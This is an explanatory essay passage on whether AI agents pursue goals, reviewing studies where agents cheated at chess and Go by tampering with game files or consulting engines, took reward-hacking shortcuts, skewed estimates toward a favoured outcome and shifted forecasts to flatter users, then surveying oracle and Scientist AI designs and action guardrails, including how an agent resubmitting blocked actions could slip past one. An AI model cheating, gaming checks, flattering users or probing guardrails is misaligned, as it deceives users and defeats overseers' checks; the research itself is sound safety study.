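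Schneier (2025), in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules*, reports hundreds of trials with each model. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of trials and succeeded in 6 percent. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11 percent and never succeeded. Both are reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they act. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried to cheat only after an explicit hint that normal play would fail.

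According to an earlier report, The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*, o1-preview cheated in all five of its first runs. Palisade's researchers suspected that the word "powerful", used in the prompt to describe the opponent, was enough to trigger this. A commenter under Schneier's post doubted that it was cheating, since the models might have correctly worked out what game they were really playing. This objection bears on whether to blame the models, but it matters less for the comparison with engines, because either way the agents tried to win in a way that no engine's search includes.

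An agent playing honestly had almost no chance of winning those games, so *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, started its games from favourable positions: thirty hard chess puzzles and twenty Go positions. The agents played Stockfish at chess and KataGo at Go, but the prompt described the opponent as another model's agent. Each agent had an hour and six restarts, and could read files and send requests to other programs as well as make moves. The prompt described a tournament meant to evaluate playing ability and invited the agent to look around the game's files, which contained a way to get help from the opponent's engine. The benchmark counted trying to use this help or altering the game as cheating, but not merely finding it.

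| Agent | Developer | Cheating at chess and Go | Average over all ten categories | Shift towards the user's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | 11% | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0% | 75% | 35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 2% | 46% | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 25% | 47% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 34% | 70% | 20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 50% | 39% | 16 |
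| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | 82% | 72% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 93% | 75% | 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 100% | 78% | 11 |

Some agents that never cheated at board games cheated at other tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in every episode of five other categories, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62 percent of the episodes on mathematical research. The rates also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own agent software with a common program, Astra's cheating rate in the games rose from 25 to 57.5 percent, Claude Opus 5's rose from 0 to 26 percent, and Kimi K3's fell by more than half.

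### One sentence in the prompt

Phan and colleagues also reran another researcher's chess test, in which the agent plays Stockfish and can ask a second engine for help. The original prompt described the test as measuring the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. They changed only that sentence, describing the test instead as measuring chess ability with other players. Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 percent and Fable 5.1's from 30 to 0.

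Each figure comes from only twenty games, but even the smaller of the two changes, from six games to none, would arise by chance in about one in fifty such comparisons. Phan and colleagues think that the original sentence set an obviously impossible task and left it unclear what the agent was expected to do. Stockfish would have played the same moves under either prompt, because it takes no input about the purpose of a game. How an agent tries to win depends on how it interprets the task. This makes its behavior easier to redirect than a fixed drive to win, but harder to vouch for, because few users will know which sentence in the prompt matters.

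Plain prohibitions worked much better on some agents than on others. With "Don't cheat!" added to the prompt, Astra and Fable 5.1 did not cheat in any chess game, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 percent of them. In another task, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs and opened them in its next action, so an agent can break a rule even after stating it.

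Agents cheated in 74.6 percent of the episodes in which they suspected a test of their honesty and in 62.3 percent of the others, whereas models that voice such suspicion have been found to behave better. Finding the planted clue gives an agent both a reason to suspect bait and an opportunity to cheat, so either the suspicion or the opportunity could explain the difference.

On matched tasks outside the board games, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often after finding one. If a weaker model doesn't cheat, the reason may therefore be that it missed the clues.

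In all these games, the agents cheated to get a result within the hour. They acted outside the game to get it, which no engine does. But the tests included no possible gain a month away, so the results don't show whether the agents have aims that far ahead.

### Forecasts that move with the listener

The last column of the table covers forecasting rather than play. Phan and colleagues asked each model for probabilities, such as the chance that regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. They asked each question with no context and again after the user had stated a belief or a planned investment, and collected a hundred replies to each version. The score is the average shift as a share of the largest shift possible in that direction. If a model's average answer is 40 percent with no context and rises to 46 for a user who believes in the treatment, it has moved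 6 of a possible 60 points, or 10 percent. If it falls to 30 for a sceptic, it has moved 10 of a possible 40, or 25 percent.

Scores ranged from 9 for Astra and Fable 5.1 to 35 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash moved 22 to 34 percent of the available distance towards a sceptic but only 1 to 7 percent towards a believer. DeepSeek V4 Pro moved about half the distance in either direction. The scores had little to do with cheating at games, since Grok 4.7 always cheated and scored 11, while DeepSeek never cheated and scored 35.

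The test probably inflates the scores in several ways. The researchers chose the seven forecasting questions because answers to them had moved in both directions in earlier trials. The users also claimed to work in the relevant field, and a good forecaster might reasonably give some weight to an expert's opinion. Half of the score comes from a question about whether the AI "bubble" will burst, asked by someone about to invest in an AI company. A user's investment is not evidence about the economy, but in an earlier trial, models also gave lower probabilities to a user who was betting on a fall, so part of that shift was not agreement with the user.

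A shift towards the user's view is flattery. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested something closer to pursuing an outcome, namely whether a model changes an estimate because of what the estimate will cause. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet with a friend depended on the answer, with money going to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the two sides. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet would land on the good side half of the time. The bias is

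bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of answers on the good side. It was 0.16 for GPT-5.6, which means 58 percent of answers, and about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means 90 percent.

This experiment is a version of the intervention test for agents, and these language models passed it without retraining. In one run with a threshold of 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started with an estimate of 54 million spots, revised its assumptions several times while promising an honest answer, and finished at 36 million, on the favorable side of the threshold. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for the donation.

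The outcome was modest and immediate, and the prompt stated it explicitly. Betley and colleagues do not claim that the models pursue such values robustly elsewhere, and a low bias might only mean that a model cared little about the bet. Some of the effect may be an attempt to please the user. When the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly. The more troubling result for forecasting came from a question that involved no bet. Claude models gave a lower chance that the AI bubble would burst when the user mentioned a possible investment in Anthropic than when the user named another company. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

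### Three differences at once

At least three differences between Stockfish and a language-model agent could explain why only the agent acted outside the chess game. The agent's model of its situation includes files, software and tournaments as well as the rules of chess. Its actions aren't limited to chess moves, because it can also write requests to other programs. Developers also trained it on the outcomes of computer tasks, where a shortcut sometimes earns the same reward as doing the task as intended. AlphaZero learned from outcomes too, but only from the results of legal games.

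The agents in Palisade's study and in CheatBench differ from engines in all three respects, so comparing them with engines cannot show which difference matters. Comparing the agents with one another gives some clues. GPT-4o and o1-preview both had broad knowledge and access to the same computer, but only o1-preview tried to cheat without a hint, so knowledge and freedom to act were not enough to make GPT-4o cheat. The extra reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models might explain the contrast, but so might o1-preview's greater ability to find a way to cheat.

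Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Thaman counted how often 13 models took improper shortcuts on computer tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and the same initial training on text, but developers then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. Thaman calls this strong evidence about the two training methods but says it does not cleanly isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because other parts of the later training also differed.

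Training on outcomes does not always have this result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose training also included reinforcement learning, took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks and took them in only 1.8 and 1.2 percent of cases on harder ones. The behavior that training rewards may matter more than the use of rewards itself. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares how often two models cheated on a coding test after different kinds of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They cheated in 0.5 and 6.4 percent of cases after ordinary training, and in 52 and 13 percent after training that rewarded cheating.

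The actions available to a model also affect how often it takes shortcuts. When Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks harder to fool, the average rate of shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task completion fell only from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. This does not show what the models would do on an ordinary office computer, where opportunities for shortcuts remain.

### An experiment that would separate them

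A better experiment would copy one network trained only to predict text and continue training each copy differently. The copies would then play the same chess positions in the same environment, with the same chance to get help. The table shows which copies we would expect to cheat under each of three explanations.

| Further training | If knowledge and tools are enough | If any training on outcomes is enough | If training must reward shortcuts |
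|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cheats | Plays honestly | Plays honestly |
| Imitating good answers | Cheats | Plays honestly | Plays honestly |
| Rewards for legal wins only | Cheats | Cheats | Plays honestly |
| Rewards for any recorded win | Cheats | Cheats | Cheats |

Each copy would also play under narrower conditions. In one, a program would accept only legal moves, as an engine does. Every copy would then have to play honestly, so we would measure how often each one tries to do something else. In another, the tools would remain but the prompt and files would not mention an engine. The openness of the model itself is harder to vary, because nobody can remove a language model's knowledge of computers without retraining it from the start. A model that has read only chess games lacks that knowledge, but it also can't write a request to another program, so one combination of the three differences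 may be impossible to build.

The choice of starting model affects what the results mean. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning produces reward hacking, used models from late 2024 because reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became a standard part of training soon afterwards, and earlier exposure to it could distort the results. Models from that period also largely predate the reports of agents cheating at chess. A newer base model may have been trained on those reports, and could cheat because it predicts that an AI agent would. *Olmo 3* (2025), however, documents the separate training stages of one model family, from the base model through supervised and preference training to reinforcement learning, and includes reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. Researchers could use these stages without paying for all of the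 training themselves.

The copy without further training needs its own test, because it does not follow instructions. Researchers could show it the log of a tournament and let it write the next entry, which a program would carry out as a move or a request. A pure predictor should behave like the player the log describes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) similarly aimed to predict the moves of human chess players at each level of skill, which meant reproducing weak players' mistakes. If the log describes an honest club player who is losing, a pure predictor should write a plausible losing move. If the copy cheated as often for the honest player as for a known cheat, and more often as the position got worse, that would suggest that something in the copy was aiming to win.

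The giraffe question could serve the same purpose. Researchers could place an estimate inside a document and add an editor's note, dated after the estimate, that a donation depends on the figure. The author could not have known about the donation, so a pure predictor should give the same number whether the donation requires a figure above or below the threshold. A system that chooses its output to bring about the donation would change its number. Researchers can't make this distinction in a base model with the prompts that Betley and colleagues used, because an author who knows about a bet might also skew the estimate, and an accurate prediction would reproduce the skew.

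A base model might leave the engine alone only because it doesn't know how to use one, so researchers should first check that it can continue a log in which a player openly consults an engine. To rule out occasional cheating, they would also need many more games than the twenty behind each figure in the prompt comparison. If a model cheats in none of twenty games, its true rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence. If it cheats in none of three hundred, that limit falls to 1 percent.

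## Designs for a general predictor without goals

A general predictor lacks the protections that a weather model gets from its fixed archive and closed world. Several researchers have tried to build equivalent protections into how developers score, train and deploy general predictors.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a worst case in which a question-answering machine may be arbitrarily intelligent and chooses its answers for the reward they bring. They also assume that at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, which would earn it the highest reward available. Their "counterfactual oracle" is designed to remove the machine's incentive to give that answer.

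Each time the oracle answers, there is a small chance of an erasure, in which people never see the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares it with the answer and gives the oracle a reward. In every other case, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0 and only then read the answer. If I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

Here F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a score that favours honest estimates, such as the Brier score. The oracle can't increase its reward by influencing its readers, because its reward is zero whenever anyone reads its answer. Its best answer is the value it expects F to take if nobody reads the answer.

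Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 invented companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw a forecast. When investors did see one, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the oracle learned to forecast 6, and publishing the forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The oracle's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its average squared error on published ones couldn't fall below about 19. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the oracle couldn't learn this because it received no feedback on published forecasts.

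The design therefore gives up accuracy wherever people react to the answer. It also learns slowly. With one erasure in every hundred answers, users have to ask 10,000 questions to give the oracle 100 scored examples. A machine must be able to check the answers, and the check has to happen even when nobody has read them. If users ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody must still test the treatment after an erasure. Users also can't put an erased question to a second oracle, even to replace a flood warning, because the first oracle's best answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

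Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, moves the erasures out of the real world. His systems learn a model of the real world, build a second model that deliberately differs from it, find the best action in the second model, and perform that action in the real world. In his version of the oracle, erasures happen only in the second model, so no user goes without an answer. But the oracle has to infer from its model what would happen if nobody read the answer, and the inference is never tested against a real erasure.

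Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that seem safe, such as company names. A harmless-looking answer can still change events, so Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone announces it. Combining short answers is also risky, because two oracles that each choose among 32 answers can together give 1,024 combinations, some of which might be dangerous even if no single answer is.

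### Recording claims as claims

Both oracle designs start with a machine that seeks reward and remove its opportunities. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues instead try to train a predictor that never develops preferences about outcomes, and they begin by changing the training data.

A language model learns to write what a salesman, a conspiracy theorist or a person afraid of dying would write next. For Scientist AI, a program would first turn most sources into records of who made each claim, where and when. The Flat Earth Society's assertion that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts.

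The predictor then has to explain why each person made the claim, and it must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose one in ten compounds of a certain kind lowers blood pressure, and a manufacturer would announce success for 90 percent of those that work and 60 percent of those that don't. The announcement raises the probability that the compound works from 10 percent to only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54) = 14 percent. A language model that continued the manufacturer's press release would write that the compound works, but a predictor asked whether it works should answer 14 percent. If an independent hospital would report success for 80 percent of working compounds and 5 percent of the others, its report alone would raise the probability to 64 percent.

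This arrangement also addresses part of the problem of imitating a misleading author, because the user asks about the compound instead of asking for the next page of a paper. It works only if statements phrased as facts keep their ordinary meaning on subjects where the data contain few confirmed facts, such as people's intentions. Otherwise, the answer to "Is this true?" might reflect what people usually say. Bengio and colleagues propose checking for this by comparing answers to factual questions with answers to questions about what people claim, and by testing whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. They specify what the program that sorts the records must do, but they have not written it.

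### A fixed target and a training process that ignores effects

The predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, which weights possible causal models of the world by how well they fit the recorded data and by a prior that favours shorter descriptions. The prior and the data determine the correct answer to every question. The training loss is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior everywhere, so no answer can score better because of what it would bring about. The posterior can be mistaken if the data are poor, but Bengio and colleagues call it honest because it doesn't adjust its answers according to the effects they would have.

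No computer can calculate this posterior exactly, so the predictor approximates it. A second network, the Explainer, generates explanations made up of intermediate statements relevant to a question, much like the steps of a proof. The predictor assigns a probability to each statement, and the system averages over several explanations.

A posterior might also give weight to hypotheses that contain scheming agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that these hypotheses would raise the predicted risk of harm and so make the system more cautious. Their argument does not cover Paul Christiano's case, in which the agents inside a hypothesis produce its forecasts and could make the predicted risk misleadingly low.

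Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that neither the updates nor the choice between saved versions may depend on what the predictor's answers have caused or would cause. This rules out rewarding outcomes and selecting for live accuracy. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, selecting for live accuracy taught simulated learners to shift their own data. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, and if developers later observe the effects of its answers, they can add them to the dataset for the next training run.

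Bengio and colleagues illustrate the mathematical version of this requirement with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The chance of a step to the right equals the chance the predictor announces, but is never below 25 percent or above 75, so any forecast within that range is correct. A predictor could steer the marker to position +5 without making a wrong forecast by announcing 75 percent whenever the marker was to the left of +5 and 25 percent whenever it was to the right.

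Consequence-invariance excludes the rule that steers the marker to +5. Nothing in the prior or the data distinguishes left from right, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75 percent at +3 must announce 25 percent at −3. A predictor following the excluded rule announces 75 percent at both. Consequence-invariance still allows a rule that always pulls the marker back to 0, because that rule stays the same when left and right are swapped.

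Real events have fewer such symmetries. A bank's survival and its failure follow from known facts in different ways, so no symmetry swaps them, and the mathematical condition gives little protection in such cases. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection depends on how many symmetries exist, and say they have not analysed this. They apply the condition to the training process rather than to each predictor along the way, because a half-trained predictor makes lopsided errors by accident.

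### Announced answers as interventions

People will act on the predictor's answers, so the design has to distinguish what an announcement is evidence of from what it causes. If a forecaster announces a 90 percent risk of flooding, an observer can infer that the rivers are probably high already, because high rivers lead forecasters to raise their numbers. If a technician types "90 percent" into the warning system as a test, the number is not evidence about the rivers, but people may still leave their homes. Scientist AI has to treat its own announcements like the typed number, so that they can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. Developers could teach this with small artificial situations in which predictions affect results.

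Code outside the predictor, called the scaffold, decides which answer to release. It looks for a number q such that

q = Q(event, given that the system announces q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. This is a self-consistent forecast. When there are several, as for the bank with three correct forecasts, the scaffold chooses by a rule that people have written down and can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. When there is none, it can choose the number that comes closest. The predictor itself never makes this choice.

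Finally, a guardrail checks the answer. The designers describe a harmful event in words, and the predictor estimates the event's log odds both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds by at least a set threshold. Suppose the event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the answer is withheld, and the threshold is 0.5. An answer that doubles this risk raises the log odds by 0.69, so the system withholds it. An answer that raises the risk by a fifth adds only 0.18, so the system releases it.

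Ten answers of that kind could multiply the odds by six if their effects compounded. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume, or check for each deployment, that the combined effect of all released answers stays within a limit. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious option. That would be wrong if the system withheld a warning about contaminated water, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

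### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even with an honest target, training might stop at an imperfect predictor whose errors happen to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, would raise the log odds of the harmful event by more than the total limit, compared with a system that never answered. They prove that

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

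All possible predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are random, as they are before training. C is the largest factor by which training can raise the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million, no matter when training stopped.

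The proof is that if the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R in every band, the average over the bands is also at most C × R, however training distributes its results among them. The argument therefore depends on the claim that C and R are both small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, it might have to underestimate the risk of 100 replies to each of them. If 1 percent of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

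Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every reply, so its mistakes can have a common cause. A network that underrated the danger of cutting someone off from friends could misjudge thousands of replies as a result. If one predictor in 100,000 at some loss level had that flaw, and the flaw was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 10⁻⁵ however many users the calculation included. Bengio and colleagues also concede that harmful predictors can be much less rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

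Nobody has measured R, and estimating it by sampling would be difficult. Networks with random parameters almost never predict well, so a sample of them would contain practically none from the low-loss bands that training reaches. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics for estimating rare states might help.

The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards harm. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some property that affects training, such as the steepness of the loss around them. The older dispute over whether training favours predictors that choose their answers for the consequences is in effect about C. If such predictors are simpler, or easier for training to reach, C could be large even though no reward depends on consequences. One proposed test compares predictors with similar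 losses to see whether the quantities visible to the training program can identify the dangerous ones.

Experiments could refute the claims more easily than confirm them. If researchers trained many predictors, searched them for dangerous behaviour and found a lot of it in one band, R or C would have to be large. Finding none would prove little, because they might have missed it. Bengio and colleagues also offer an argument that does not need C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so it is safe if the posterior's guarded answers are safe, but real training stops well before that point.

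The bound measures danger by the posterior's estimates, not by actual outcomes. If a chemical is toxic but the data contain no sign of it, the guardrail can approve it and the predictor will not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that others build on the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

They also don't claim to solve the problem of knowledge that the predictor can't put into words. Its parameters might encode something that never appears among the Explainer's statements, and an optimiser hidden there could give coherent explanations while distorting only the estimates of harm. They reply that such distortion would require the same coordinated errors as any other dangerous predictor. If so, safety in this case also depends on R and C.

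### Answering with a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle assumes nobody reads its answer, which is false once somebody does. The paper also objects that a system that picks one of several self-consistent answers makes a decision about the user's life on grounds not given in the question.

Heitzig's example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. If the oracle announces 0.1, investors leave and 0.1 is correct. Announcing 0.8 or 0.9 would also be correct. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

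The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if a reader adopted some part of it as their own estimate. The reader may also adopt none of it, so the set always includes the probability that would result if the oracle declined to answer. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists, and the oracle reports it.

When the oracle has to answer with an interval, the calculation can be simple. Suppose the startup has a 0.4 chance of succeeding if the oracle declines to answer. Announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it further, and the sequence approaches 0.1. The oracle therefore reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. The same calculation gives the bank a 10 to 14.6 percent chance of failing. This calculation works only if a higher forecast never lowers the chance and people react to a range no more strongly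 than they would to some number inside it.

The founder might not welcome this neutrality, because the interval leaves out 0.9, a forecast that would have come true and served her better. Heitzig also describes a variant that must include every self-consistent number. It gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.9, which treats the possible futures equally but gives her very little information. He leaves open which rule is better, so people still have to choose one.

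Both rules refer only to the sets, not to whether the startup succeeds, and the system can't alter them. The Scientist AI scaffold may deliberately prefer the less harmful forecast, which gives whoever defines "harm" some influence over the outcome. Heitzig sees his method as a possible rule for the scaffold, not as a rival design.

His method needs an estimate of how people would react to every set the oracle might report. Only the reaction to the set it actually reports can be observed, and he lists estimating the other reactions as an open problem.

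### Pressure to add agency

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that competitors would overtake a system that only predicts, because useful systems run experiments, search databases and adjust to what they find, which usually involves planning. They answer that the scaffold can do these things under explicit rules without changing the predictor. The predictor's training must not reward it for using tools to steer the world.

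This answer shows that a system could act even if its predictor isn't trained on outcomes, but not that it would perform as well as systems trained on outcomes, as reasoning models already are. A company that had built a Scientist AI could probably improve its results on many tasks by rewarding the predictor for successful actions, but the safety argument would then no longer apply. Anyone else with a copy of the parameters could do the same.

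The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would also be expensive to build. It doesn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people, so developers would have to train a large network from scratch on rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment, to test whether the method improves safety and reasoning.

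### Predictions as a guardrail for agents

Developers who want the abilities of an agent could use a predictor to check each action before the agent takes it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this with ordinary language models. One copy of a model proposed an action, and another copy predicted the action's consequences and any violation of safety rules. In the advisory version, the agent could ask for a prediction and ignore it. In the mandatory version, a program blocked actions that the predictor flagged as unsafe, and the agent had to propose another.

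The table gives results for digital office tasks, on scales from 0 to 100. The safety score measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, files and the flow of information.

| Model | Safety: none | Safety: advisory | Safety: mandatory | Completion: none | Completion: advisory | Completion: mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
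| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Mandatory checks raised the safety score of every model, by between 2.7 and 10.1 points, but GLM completed much less of its work. Advice helped two models and hurt two. In simulated household tasks, the benefit mostly disappeared. Mandatory checks raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20.4 to 33.0 percent, but it fell slightly for Qwen and GPT, and from 28.3 to 21.2 percent for GLM. With mandatory checks, models processed about 6.3 times as much text per office task as they did without predictions, and 3.2 times as much per household task.

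The predictions were often poor. Most actions are safe, so a predictor can be accurate overall and still miss most of the risky ones. If 5 actions in 100 are risky and it catches only one, without false alarms, it is right 96 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues found that several models had high accuracy but missed most risks, and the share they caught often fell sharply beyond the next action. Bengio and colleagues worry about harm that builds up over many steps, where these predictors were weakest.

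Better predictions might not have been enough. Replacing Qwen's predictions with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points and lowered its completion score by 10.5. When the researchers inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone is weak evidence that a guardrail works.

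They also replaced the predictions with the results of running each action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the task. In one case, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further.

These predictors were general language models, not trained to approximate a posterior, so the results don't test Scientist AI directly. Scientist AI's guardrail would also estimate how an action affects the eventual risk of harm, whereas running the action in a copy shows only its immediate result. The experiments still cast doubt on the assumption that a series of individually acceptable steps will be acceptable as a whole.

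An agent whose actions must all be checked can also revise a blocked action and submit it again. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in twenty, and the agent submits ten harmful versions with independent chances of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An agent that learned from each refusal could raise that probability, much as a search over weather interventions finds the errors in its forecasting model. Bengio and colleagues' bound covers the predictor that does the checking, but not an agent that searches for the predictor's mistakes.
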